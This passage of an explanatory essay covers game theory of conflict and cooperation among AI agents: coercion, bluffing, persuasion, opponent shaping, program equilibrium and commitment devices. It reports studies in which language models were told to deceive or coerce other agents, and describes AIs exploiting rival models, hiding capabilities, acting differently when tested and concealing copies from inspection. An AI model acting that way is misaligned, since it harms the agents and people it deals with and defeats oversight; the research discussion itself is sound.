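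Of the several obstacles the Center on Long-Term Risk describes, the most serious is probably that agents may demand more when failure hurts them less. Once Bob no longer suffers from the advertisements, he might tell his agent to refuse every time. Alice would then burn $100 after every refusal and gain nothing, so she would return to advertisements. She has reason to accept the arrangement only if it does not encourage Bob to resist more, and researchers have not settled how she could check this.

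Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, since some favour one agent and some another. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments makes improvements much more common but also makes it harder to choose among them. Moreover, showing that an improvement is better for every agent than their default strategies does not show that each agent would choose it over every other strategy available.

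A surrogate goal may work only if an agent adopts it before making other bargaining commitments, because an agent that sets its demands first does so without caring about the surrogate threats they may provoke. Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then leave no humans to approve the change. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks such mistakes are likely enough to be worth preventing.

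None of these arrangements would satisfy an agent that wants the damage itself. If A would gain by crippling B, burning money won't give it what attacking B's data centres would. Surrogate goals therefore help most when A makes threats only to get something from B.

### When coercion leads to destruction

A can coerce B for a long time instead of destroying it if B would rather meet A's demands than risk its own destruction to escape them. Suppose B earns 50 per period, has a discount factor of 0.95 and pays A a tribute of 20. Paying forever leaves B with 30 per period, worth 30/(1 − 0.95) = 600. B could instead try to destroy A. If it succeeded, it would keep all 50 per period, worth 1,000, and if it failed, it would be destroyed and get nothing. B therefore attacks only if its chance of success is above 60%. If the tribute were 45, paying forever would be worth only 100 to B, so it would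 attack if its chance of success were above 10%.

B's decision depends on the tribute it expects to pay later as well as on the current demand. If B pays 20 now but expects to pay 45 from the next period on, complying is worth 30 + 0.95 × 100 = 125, and B attacks if its chance of winning is above 12.5%. A could reduce the risk of attack by committing not to raise the tribute. This is the reverse of throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken, because A gives up the ability to demand more rather than the ability to back down.

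The severity of the punishment A threatens also matters. If an automatic system would cut B's power for a day, a false alarm harms both sides only a little and they can carry on. If the system would destroy B, a 1% chance of a false alarm per period adds up to about a 40% chance of destruction over 50 periods, even if B always complies. A larger threat may frighten B more, but it also gives B a stronger reason to attack the system that would carry it out.

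## How can one agent deceive or steer another?

A threat works by changing what a rival expects. An agent can also change those expectations with words, evidence or its own conduct, and it gains most when it knows something the rival does not.

### Bluffing about strength

In the dispute over data centres worth 100, A wins a fight with probability 0.6 and loses 10 by fighting, so a fight is worth 50 to A. Suppose B would lose either 5 or 25 by fighting, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A tough B would lose 5, so a fight is worth 35 to it and it accepts any demand up to 65. A weak B would lose 25, so a fight is worth only 15 to it and it accepts any demand up to 85.

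If A demands 65, B always accepts. If A demands 85, a weak B accepts and a tough B fights, so A gets an average of 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 50 = 67.5. A therefore demands 85. Half the time B is tough and they fight, which destroys 15, although a settlement at 65 would have left A better off and B no worse off. Private information is therefore one answer to Fearon's puzzle about fighting.

A would stop gambling if it thought B was more than about 57% likely to be tough. A weak B therefore has reason to feign strength, because it saves 20 if A lowers the demand from 85 to 65. It might display spare generators or refuse small requests that it could easily grant. A tough B has less reason to prove its strength, and in this example it gains nothing by doing so, because a demand of 65 leaves it with exactly what it would get from fighting.

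A has reason to spy on B. If it always knew which B it faced, it would demand 65 from the tough one and 85 from the weak one, for an average of 75. That is 7.5 more than it gets by gambling, so the information is worth 7.5 to A.

An agent can sometimes benefit from looking weak. For example, an agent that hides how fast it is growing can make a preventive war against it less likely.

### What talk can achieve

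If agent B tells agent A "I am tough", A learns nothing, because B would want A to believe this whether or not it were true. Economists call messages cheap talk when they are free to send and the listener cannot check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of verifiable disclosure, in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie.

Cheap talk can still carry some information if the two sides' aims overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't, and a receiver whose action affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reports only a range that contains the truth, and the reports are more informative when the two sides' aims are closer.

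For example, suppose B controls a shared power supply, and A needs some amount between 0 and 100 units, with every amount equally likely. B wants to give A exactly what it needs, but A wants 10 units more than that. Each agent's loss is the square of the difference between what A receives and what that agent wanted A to receive. If B believed A's figures, A would report 10 units more than it needs, so B cannot believe an exact figure.

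But B can believe A if A says only whether it needs more or less than 30. B then gives A 15 or 65, the middle of the range A reports. If A needs exactly 30, it would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no preference between them. If it needs less than 30 it prefers 15, and if it needs more it prefers 65, so it has nothing to gain by lying. The table shows the most informative reports that B can believe.

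| Extra units A wants | What A can credibly report | What B gives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Below 13, between 13 and 47, or above 47 | 7, 30 or 73 |
| 10 | Below 30 or above 30 | 15 or 65 |
| 25 or more | Nothing | 50 |

The temptation to exaggerate hurts A as well as B, because a capable target discounts what it hears. If A could only tell the truth, B would give it exactly what it needed, which would always be 10 less than A wanted, a loss of 100. With only two possible reports, A's average loss is about 408.

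### Choosing what to reveal

A target that ignores words may still respond to evidence, and A can often decide what evidence there will be. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) found in *Bayesian Persuasion* that this can often work even on a fully rational target that knows the sender chose the evidence to suit itself. In their example, a prosecutor picks which tests and witnesses a judge will see, but must report the results honestly.

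The same numbers apply to two agents. B complies with A's wishes only if it thinks A is at least 50% likely to be strong, and it starts out thinking the chance is 30%. Without evidence, B never complies. If A takes a public test that always reveals whether it is strong, B complies 30% of the time.

A does better with a lenient test, which a strong agent always passes and a weak one passes three times in seven. Out of 100 agents like A, all 30 strong ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 weak ones. Half of the agents that pass are strong, so a pass raises B's estimate that A is strong to exactly 50%, and B complies. The lenient test therefore raises compliance to 60%, even though B knows that only 30% of such agents are strong and that A picked the test for its leniency.

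B's estimates must still average 30% across the possible results, which limits how often A can get B to comply. The highest possible rate is the starting estimate divided by the level that B requires, here 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If B complied only when it was at least 75% sure, A could get compliance 40% of the time, and if B required 90%, a third of the time.

The evidence benefits A but, on average, not B. Without a test, B refuses everyone, which is the right choice for the 70 weak agents. With the lenient test, B rightly complies with 30 strong agents and rightly refuses 40 weak ones, so it is again right 70 times in 100.

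Kamenica and Gentzkow's argument depends heavily on their assumption that the sender cannot hide or distort the result once it is known. If a weak A could secretly retake the test until it passed, every A would pass. B would know this, keep its estimate at 30% and refuse. A may therefore gain by letting an outsider run the test, since otherwise B has no reason to trust the result.

It is debatable whether the lenient test is deceptive. B correctly believes that an agent that passes is 50% likely to be strong, and A has told no lies. But a survey, *AI Deception (2025)*, uses a wider definition that requires neither a false statement nor an intention to mislead. It counts a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's, acts reasonably on it, and so benefits or could benefit the sender. A weak agent that passed the test knowing it was weak would be deceptive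 under this definition.

### When to use a deception

Many means of deception stop working once the target notices them. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) studied when a government should use such a resource. His examples include double agents, cracked codes, new weapons and sudden changes in standard procedures. Each use risks revealing the resource, so a government has to decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important occasion that may come later.

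Suppose an AI, A, has secretly found a way to read B's messages, but acting on what it reads would reveal this. Acting would gain A 10 on 99 occasions out of 100 and 1,000 on the other one. If A discounts each later occasion by a further 2%, partly to allow for the chance that B finds the leak, saving the secret for the big occasion is worth about 329, so A lets the ordinary occasions pass. A would use the secret on an ordinary occasion only if it discounted each later one by about 50% or more.

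On average, B deals with A 99 times without seeing any sign of deception before the big occasion. Axelrod warned that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. In this example, B's confidence is based on occasions when A had no reason to deceive it. B would do better to estimate how much A could gain by deceiving it now than to count how often A has been honest.

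Axelrod also suggested that better observation technology may increase the potential for surprise. An agent that sees more of its rival may also rely more on what it sees, which gives the rival more ways to mislead it. For example, an AI that reads all of its rival's logs could be misled through them if the rival knows which logs it reads.

A liar that is exposed can also lose its victim's trust. If B's trust is worth 10 per period to A, and A's discount factor is 0.95, the trust that A would lose from the next period on is worth 0.95 × 10/0.05 = 190. A lie that gains A 20 is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below about 10.5%. For a lie that gains 100, the limit is about 53%, and a lie that gains more than 190 is worthwhile even if exposure is certain.

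A's fear of being caught lying therefore protects B best in small matters. It hardly protects B from a lie meant to destroy B, because A would have no use for B's trust afterwards. Other agents might still find out and refuse to deal with A, so A has more to lose if they can see it lie.

### Provoking others, and the cost of distrust

An agent may want its rivals to fight each other, as the weakest player does in the three-way duel. Baliga and Sjostrom analysed this kind of manipulation in 2012. In their model, two players each choose a hawkish or a dovish action without knowing the other's exact preferences. An outsider with an extreme agenda sends a message that both can hear, without offering payment or making threats.

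The effect of an outsider's message depends on how each player responds to aggression. If each becomes more hawkish when it expects the other to be hawkish, an outsider that wants conflict can push both towards it. In games like Chicken, where each prefers to back down if the other is aggressive, an outsider that wants conflict can't manipulate them. An outsider that wants peace can, but its message makes one player more dovish and the other more hawkish.

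In the earlier example of mutual fear, each agent attacks if it thinks the other is more than 25% likely to attack. Suppose A and B both put this chance at 15% and live in peace, until a third agent, C, announces that war is coming. A may doubt the announcement and still worry that B will believe it. If that worry raises A's estimate above 25%, A attacks. B can reason the same way, so C's announcement may come true even though it was baseless. A and B could agree beforehand to ignore C, but that would be risky if C sometimes had real information. If the agents are AIs, C might also stage a cyberattack on A that seemed to come from B.

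Skill at deception can cause a fight even when nobody is lying. Suppose A will strike first if it thinks B is more than 25% likely to attack, and it currently puts the chance at 30%. A peaceful B always sends a reassurance, such as a record of its plans. An aggressive B tries to forge the same record. If forgeries succeed half the time, a convincing record lowers A's estimate to 0.15/(0.15 + 0.7), or about 18%, and A waits. If they succeed 90% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 28%, and A attacks even if the record is genuine. The success rate above which A attacks is about 78%.

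Above that rate, a peaceful B cannot reassure A. B can work this out too, so it has reason to expect an attack and to strike first. This is the spiral of mutual fear that Schelling studied. Similarly, in bargaining, a tough B cannot convince A that it will fight over a demand of 85, even when this is true, because a weak B would say the same.

### Shaping what a rival learns

Many AI agents learn by trial and error, repeating actions that have brought them more reward. A rival that controls part of that reward can influence what they learn, much as a trainer teaches an animal with food. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

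Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method for it that they named LOLA. An ordinary learning agent adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, in whatever direction raises its own score, and treats the other agent as a fixed part of its surroundings. A LOLA agent tries to raise the score that it will have after the other agent has taken its next learning step. If θ1 and θ2 are the two agents' parameters and V1 is the first agent's expected score, it tries to raise

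V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2),

where Δθ2 is the step that an ordinary learner in the second agent's place would take. Because that step depends on how the first agent behaves, the first agent can steer it.

Suppose A pays B a rate x for each unit of work, and B does y units. Each unit is worth 1 to A, so A's score is (1 − x)y. B's score is xy − y²/2, where y²/2 is the burden of its effort. When x and y are both 0.2, an ordinary learner in A's place would lower x, because each unit increase in x reduces A's score by 0.2 if y stays fixed. A LOLA agent would raise x, because it also accounts for how B learns. B works more when x exceeds y, and if its step size is 0.5, each unit increase in x raises its next y by 0.5. That extra work is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to A, which is more than the 0.2 A loses by paying a higher rate.

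Foerster and colleagues tried the method in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where each player scores −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect.

| Pair of agents | Average scores per round |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 and −1.99 |
| LOLA agent and ordinary learner | −1.28 and −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 and −1.04 |

The ordinary learners learned to defect against each other. Two LOLA agents usually learned tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying each other's last move. When a LOLA agent met an ordinary learner, it steered the learner and came out ahead, but the ordinary learner also did better than it would have against another ordinary learner.

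LOLA works best when an agent can read the other's parameters. In a more complex game, two agents collect coloured coins and cooperate by leaving each other's colour alone. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they could read each other's parameters, compared with about 60% when they had to infer them from behaviour. *COLA (2022)* points out another weakness. A LOLA agent assumes its opponent is an ordinary learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, both are wrong, and neither accounts for the other's attempts to shape its learning.

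### Shaping language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the idea to language models. Two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B, played repeated games. One copy, an ordinary learner, updated after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after its opponent had done so several times, and received a running count of past outcomes. Training therefore rewarded the shaper for its effect on what the opponent learned.

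In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and scored 1 each. Against the shaper, an ordinary learner scored 0.10 and the shaper scored 3.96. The shaper cooperated often at first, then less often, but enough to keep its opponent cooperating, and finally almost never. It did better than any of Press and Dyson's extortion strategies could. In Chicken, the shaper quickly stopped swerving, and its opponent learned to give way.

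The same method can benefit both sides. In the Stag Hunt, a game where both players do best if they coordinate, two ordinary learners averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and its opponent both scored 3.96.

The exploited learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma could have scored at least 1 per round by always defecting. It kept cooperating because each update was small and the shaper managed what it experienced between updates. An agent that could compare its results with what it would get by always defecting would have stopped cooperating. The models also chose single-word moves and could not talk, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a shaper would do against a capable agent that can reason about what is happening to it.

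Agents can also adapt without changing their parameters, by responding to what has happened so far in the same game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied this with small sequence models, which predict what comes next from the history so far. They trained an agent against many different fixed strategies, so that it learned to work out which one it faced and respond well. They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that adapts to its opponent will also adapt to unfair treatment.

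When Weis and colleagues trained two extortionists against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating until both did. Press and Dyson's extortionists, whose rules are fixed, gain nothing from each other. Cooperation also emerged when agents played half their games with other learners and half with random fixed strategies. But the agents ended up defecting against each other if they met only other learners, or if the experimenters told them who their opponent was. These experiments used only the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it is uncertain whether extortion would lead to cooperation in more complex conflicts.

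Language gives a learning agent another way to exploit its opponent. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) designed a game in which two agents exchange messages and then divide coins. Each agent holds rock, paper or scissors, and the one with the winning hand values each coin at 10 while the other values it at 1. The agents do best over time if they report their hands truthfully and always give the coins to whoever values them more.

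Piche and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. The small model learned to exploit the large one. It sometimes argued that it should get the coins because scissors beat rock, and the large model went along with this. The small model could win without greater general ability because it could practise against an opponent that never changed.

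Reciprocity was a good defence against exploitation. Piche and colleagues trained agents with a shaping method that led them to cooperate with cooperators and punish greed. When they then trained a new agent to exploit one of these, it learned to cooperate instead, because nothing else earned it more. Against greedy agents, the reciprocating agents averaged 26.2 per round to their opponents' 30.0, while unconditional cooperators averaged 17.5 to their opponents' 50.6. But two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and the method needs information about the other agent's payoffs during training.

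### A test of persuasion, deception and coercion

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic comparison of how well AI agents persuade, deceive and coerce one another. Deception and coercion have their usual meanings in the paper, but persuasion includes framing and social pressure as well as honest argument.

The study used five simulated workplaces. In each, the researchers told one agent, A, to pursue a goal using one of these three kinds of influence, and compared the results with runs in which A had no such instruction. The other agent, B, got the same instructions every time. In three of the workplaces, B had to approve or reject A's requests. All three kinds of influence raised the approval rate there, and deception raised it most. In the other two workplaces, A and B were peers.

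In one of the peer settings, two assistants, A and B, negotiated a meeting time for their employers. Each saw only its own employer's calendar, which had eight possible hours. Each employer's preferred hour was always inconvenient for the other, and exactly one hour was acceptable to both. A scored 1 for its employer's preferred hour, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an inconvenient one or for no meeting. Six models played A, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and three played B. Each row of the table covers at least about 2,000 runs.

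| A's instruction | A got its preferred hour | No meeting | A's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiate fairly | 2.7% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% | 0.51 |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% | 0.78 |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% | 0.54 |

Fair negotiators nearly always settled on the hour that suited both employers. Persuasion got A its preferred hour far more often, but so many negotiations broke down that A gained nothing on average. Coercion helped A very little. Only deception clearly improved A's results, and it made B's worse because B's employer always had something else scheduled at A's preferred hour.

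How well persuasion worked depended on the target. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played B, A got its preferred hour in under 1% of runs. Sonnet offered a compromise in 94% of them, but A often held out, and 62% ended without a meeting. A got its preferred hour in 47% of runs with Gemma 4 31B and 62% with GPT-5.4 mini. Trying to persuade was therefore a gamble much like demanding 85 in the bargaining example, because it succeeded against an opponent that yielded but ended badly for both sides against a firm one.

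Deception worked even on Sonnet, which gave A its preferred hour in 53% of the deception runs. The persuasion and deception instructions gave A the same goal and told it to hold out for its preferred hour, so the difference in results probably comes from the permission to lie. B could not see A's calendar, so it could not check a claim that, say, every other hour was taken.

The coercion results are harder to interpret. In these runs, A could file a permanent negative review of B's employer or report B for misconduct, which might lead to B's suspension. The researchers did not allow A to give up its preferred hour, and they mistakenly stopped the runs after 8 messages instead of 12. All the failed negotiations were still going on at that point, so some might have ended in a deal, and coercion may work better than the table suggests.

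The deception's success may have depended heavily on the setting. The theory of cheap talk implies that B should give little weight to what A says about its own calendar, because A gains by exaggerating. But B had no particular reason to suspect a colleague's assistant of lying, and the two never met again, so A would have lost nothing if B's employer had later discovered the lie. Agents that dealt with each other every week could learn to discount or punish such claims, as Piche and colleagues' reciprocating agents punished greed.

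In the other peer setting, two AI researchers, A and B, worked on separate ideas and shared a forum. A had instructions to draw B away from its project without fabricating anything, and could do this only through the findings it posted. These instructions raised the share of runs in which B substantially changed direction. The increase averaged 21 percentage points and exceeded 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both parts, but several models had little or no influence as A.

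In some runs, Smith and colleagues suggested tactics to A, such as running genuine tests and using the results to argue that B's promising finding lay within the margin of error. Like the prosecutor choosing evidence, A uses only true numbers but decides which ones B will see. B also seems more likely to change direction in longer runs. In a small trial with one pair of models, it did so in 20% of runs with 8 turns and 64% of runs with 16.

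These experiments measure what the models can do when told to influence another agent, not how often they would try it unprompted. The models may also have behaved differently if they suspected a test. B had no warning that A might want B's project to fail, and a target with that warning could have asked why A had chosen those particular tests.

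## Could agents that can inspect and bind themselves avoid fighting?

In the calendar experiment, A's lies worked because B could not look at A's calendar. Two AIs might be able to check much more than a calendar, because an AI is a file that another AI can read, copy and run. If they could also bind themselves to keep their promises, they might have little reason to fight.

### The optimistic case

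Clifton describes two things that AIs might do and states cannot. An AI could copy itself and let a rival inspect the copies until the rival understood what the AI had committed to do. Two rivals could also make a "value handshake" by building a successor AI whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Inspection would reveal private information and the successor would make promises binding, which would reduce the two best-known obstacles to a settlement.

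Agents that could inspect and bind themselves would lose much of their reason to destroy or rule a rival. In the example of preventive war, A attacked because B could not bind itself to hand over 130 of its later income. When the risk of revolt was high, A did better to destroy B than to rule it, but B could remove that risk by binding itself never to revolt. These terms might be terrible for B, but it would survive, and A would not need to guard it.

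### A program that cooperates with its own copy

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how much agents can gain by reading each other's code. In Tennenholtz's version of a game, each player submits a program, and the programs can read each other before choosing an action. This uses John von Neumann's idea that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects.

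As before, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. If A and B both submit Tennenholtz's program, the texts match, both programs cooperate and each player gets −1. If B submits any other program, the texts differ and A's program defects. B then gets −2 at best, so it has no reason to switch. The two programs form a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium between submitted programs. They cooperate even though the game is played only once, because B cannot change its move without changing its program's text, which would make A's program defect.

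Tennenholtz proved that the same trick works in any game. Players can use it to sustain any outcome they could reach by choosing their actions independently, provided that each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimize its payoff. If a player submits a different program, the other players' programs punish it. The possible outcomes range from fair to very lopsided. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since neither player gains by switching programs when the other's program always defects.

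The original program is very fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that two people might write slightly different versions of it, which would defect against each other. One extra space would be enough to cause this. AIs from different developers will not have identical code, so they need a program that responds to what the other will do.

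### Cooperation by proof

One such program, DupocBot, searches all mathematical proofs up to some length for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates, because a sound proof system proves only true statements.

Two copies of DupocBot seem to face a circular problem, since each will cooperate only if it can first prove that the other will. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, found that they do cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough. This follows from Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. If a proof system can show that a proof of some statement would make that statement true, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a short enough proof of it existed, both programs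 would find the proof and cooperate, making it true. The system can show this, so it can prove the statement, and the programs find that proof and cooperate.

A small change in the design can ruin this. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the open problem of what happens when it meets DupocBot. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects. With the payoffs above, DupocBot gets 0 and CupodBot gets −3. An AI that trusts its rival unless it finds proof of bad intentions could therefore lose badly to one that requires proof of good intentions, even if neither set out to exploit the other.

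These programs must also be able to prove things about their opponents. Cooper and colleagues note that this may be difficult or impossible if the opponent is a large neural network, as today's leading AIs are.

### Cooperation by simulation

Running a program is easier than proving something about it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. Oesterheld compares it to tit-for-tat, with the simulation replacing the previous round. When two copies meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on for about 19 levels on average. At the deepest level, a copy cooperates without simulating its opponent, and every copy above it then cooperates too. A program that always defects against this one would average −1.9, which is worse than the −1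 it would get by cooperating.

Simulation works on neural networks and between agents with different code, but each side has to give the other a working copy of itself, which the other could also search for weaknesses. The copy must be unable to tell that it is being simulated, or it could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

With three players, each simulation starts almost two more on average, and the simulations may never end. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which tells them when to stop. They proved that the programs can then support any outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit it to. Without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot support every outcome that Tennenholtz's fragile programs can. A group of AIs might therefore need a source of randomness that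 none of them can rig.

### Reading a rival imperfectly

An agent may not need proof or a perfect simulation of another agent to cooperate with it. Suppose A reads B's program, predicts whether B will cooperate or defect, and makes the same choice. A's predictions are right with probability q. If B cooperates, it gets −1 when A is right and −3 when A is wrong. If B defects, it gets −2 when A is right and 0 when A is wrong. B does better on average by cooperating if q is above 75%.

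Language models passed that level on simple programs some time ago. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether models could read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the names of the strategies were hidden, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced every name in the code. If A were right 88% of the time, B would get about −1.24 by cooperating and −1.76 by defecting.

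Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs for repeated games and revise them after seeing their opponent's code. Models told to deceive did not score much better than their opponents. But these programs were short scripts, and a neural network with billions of parameters is far harder to read. The accuracy an agent needs also depends on the stakes. If one wrong prediction would destroy it, it has reason to demand far more than 75%.

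### Binding promises

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extended Tennenholtz's result to agents that use any kind of conditional commitment, including contracts and hired representatives. It proved that for any two-player game, there is a single set of optional commitment devices with which the players can reach any possible outcome that gives each at least what it could secure alone.

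In their example of a fight, each player gets 2 if both fight. If only one gives way, that player gets 0 and the other gets 10. If both give way, neither gets anything. Each player does better by fighting, whatever the other does, so without commitments both fight. A fair draw for the 10 would be worth 5 to each on average, compared with the 2 each gets from fighting.

They can hold this draw without a referee. Each secretly picks a number between 0 and 1, and their devices add the two numbers and drop any whole-number part. If the result is below 0.5, B gives way. Otherwise, A does. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 make 1.3, which becomes 0.3, so B gives way. As long as one player picks at random, the other cannot improve its odds. If either player's device specifies different terms, both fight. The loser's device makes it give way, which solves the problem of indivisible stakes.

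The theorem requires each device to specify a definite action in response to every device it might meet. Devices that respond to each other's actions can fail to do this. For example, if two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by making each device respond to the other device rather than to the other's action. They also assume that both players know all the payoffs.

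The theorem does not determine which outcome the players will reach. In the fight, 5 each would be an equilibrium, but so would 8 for one and 2 for the other. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a huge number of contracts, none of which takes effect unless both parties sign the same one. They think the parties will probably manage to sign the same contract if they can talk.

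### Proving strength without exposing weakness

When agents have private information about their strength, a settlement that always keeps the peace has to satisfy each side even if it is strong. Suppose A and B dispute a prize of 100, and each is privately strong or weak with equal probability. The stronger side wins 90% of the time, and equal sides have even odds. A strong agent then expects to win 70 from fighting, before subtracting its losses. Because a weak agent can claim to be strong, a settlement that never fails must offer both sides 70 minus their losses, which is possible only if each would lose at least 20 by fighting. If they could verify each other's strength, they could split the prize 50–50 when equally strong and 90–10 otherwise, and both would prefer this to fighting if they would lose anything by it.

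Sometimes all agents prove their strength simply because they can. The strongest agents prove theirs, so rivals assume that any agent that stays silent is weaker. The next strongest then have reason to prove theirs too, and so on down.

*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) studies cases where this fails because the proof would reveal too much. In its example, inspectors who assess a country's army will also discover its weak point. Suppose country B could gain 15 in a settlement by proving its strength, but the inspection would also show country A which of B's two sites is vulnerable. If A struck the vulnerable site, A would gain 10 and B would lose 20. If A struck the other site, A would lose 15. Without the inspection, A leaves both sites alone, because it would lose 2.5 on average by guessing. After the inspection, A would strike the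 vulnerable site, and B would lose more than it gained from the settlement. B therefore refuses the inspection, and the two may go to war even though B is strong.

B can solve this by revealing its information only to an A that has already bound itself to accept the resulting settlement and leave the weak point alone. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that when agents have such devices, any outcome that wastes nothing can be an equilibrium, provided that each agent gets at least what it could expect if the others withheld their secrets and punished it. Their theorem assumes that agents cannot fake what they disclose, start with the same probabilities for each other's secrets, and share a trustworthy source of randomness, and that each device can read the others. They write that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have enough transparency or commitment ability for this.

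An agent that shares its code to prove what it will do may also reveal its secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent could place a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies would read each other in full and report only what the agents' commitments allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete everything inside.

### Settling by a mock fight

Two agents could find out who would win by holding a smaller fight and treating the result as final, instead of comparing weapons and plans item by item. In the dispute over data centres, a full-scale fight destroys 25. If losses shrink in proportion, a fight over 1% of the data centres would destroy only 0.25. But if the winner of the small fight gets everything, each side has reason to commit all its forces, and the fight may not stay small unless the agents have binding limits on the forces each can use.

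A simulated fight destroys nothing, and the agents don't have to stake the whole prize on one run. If A wins 600 of 1,000 runs, they can divide the data centres 60–40.

But the agents must first agree on the simulator, and each would want assumptions that favoured it. In its research agenda, the Effective Altruism Foundation warns that agreeing on each side's chance of winning could lead to an endless series of bargaining problems, and suggests leaving the estimate to a third party that both trust. If A has a secret weapon, it must also enter the weapon into the simulator without B learning how to counter it, which calls for something like the secure box. A mock fight can replace a long argument about strength, but only if the agents can protect their secrets and bind themselves to accept the result.

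### A shared successor

Building a successor together could make a settlement last, because A and B would hand over their machines to the successor and neither would keep the power to break the settlement. It would also remove the motive for preventive war. If the successor's goals fix B's share, that share no longer depends on how fast B would have grown.

Those goals need careful design, because simply weighting them may not produce the agreed split. Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants pencils, and they agree on proportions of 60 to 40. The simplest design gives the successor 0.6 points for each paperclip and 0.4 for each pencil. But if a paperclip and a pencil use the same amount of matter, the successor would make only paperclips, because they score more, and B would get nothing. The designers could instead set aside a fixed amount of matter for each goal, or make each additional paperclip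 or pencil count for less than the one before. For example, if the score is 0.6 times the logarithm of the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of pencils, the successor uses 60% of the matter for paperclips.

In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, rival AIs agree to such a merger, building a joint successor instead of fighting. The story shows what a settlement might look like, but it isn't evidence that real AIs would reach one.

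A successor is easier to verify than an existing rival, since A and B can watch every stage of its construction. But if B were a much better engineer, it might hide a flaw that later made the successor favour pencils. The handover is also dangerous, because whichever agent gives up its machines first can't defend itself against the other. They could transfer the machines in small lots, but each might still keep some back.

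### What inspection can miss

Even if one agent understands another's code perfectly, it may not know whether that code controls what the other agent does. The Effective Altruism Foundation gives the example of two robots that play the Prisoner's Dilemma by pressing buttons. Each can read the other's program, but neither can be sure that the program's output moves the other robot's arm. An AI could also show a rival its real program while hiding a copy of itself that has different instructions.

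Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always change what they do without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes are the ones that would exist if nobody could read any code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means both defect. Relying only on tests of a rival has the same weakness, because the rival can behave differently in any situation it can distinguish from a test. But partial transparency can still help. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas, cooperation increased as programs learned more about each other.

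The gains from peace can also make it worth choosing despite some doubt that the other agent will keep its promise. In the example of preventive war, fighting now is worth 230 to A and 150 to B. If A takes the current 100, B can promise it up to 150 of the later 300 and do no worse than by fighting. Suppose B promises the full 150, but A suspects that B has a hidden way to break its promise and leave A with only 80 later. A still prefers peace if it puts the chance of this below about 29%. If B's hidden resources would let it destroy A, leaving A with nothing later, the limit is about 13%.

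Hidden copies also need chips and electricity to do anything, and an AI may find those easier to monitor than code. This objection therefore refutes the claim that AIs could be certain of each other's intentions. But unless a small hidden force could win a war, for example because cyberattack is much easier than defence, it doesn't refute the broader claim that AIs would settle rather than fight.

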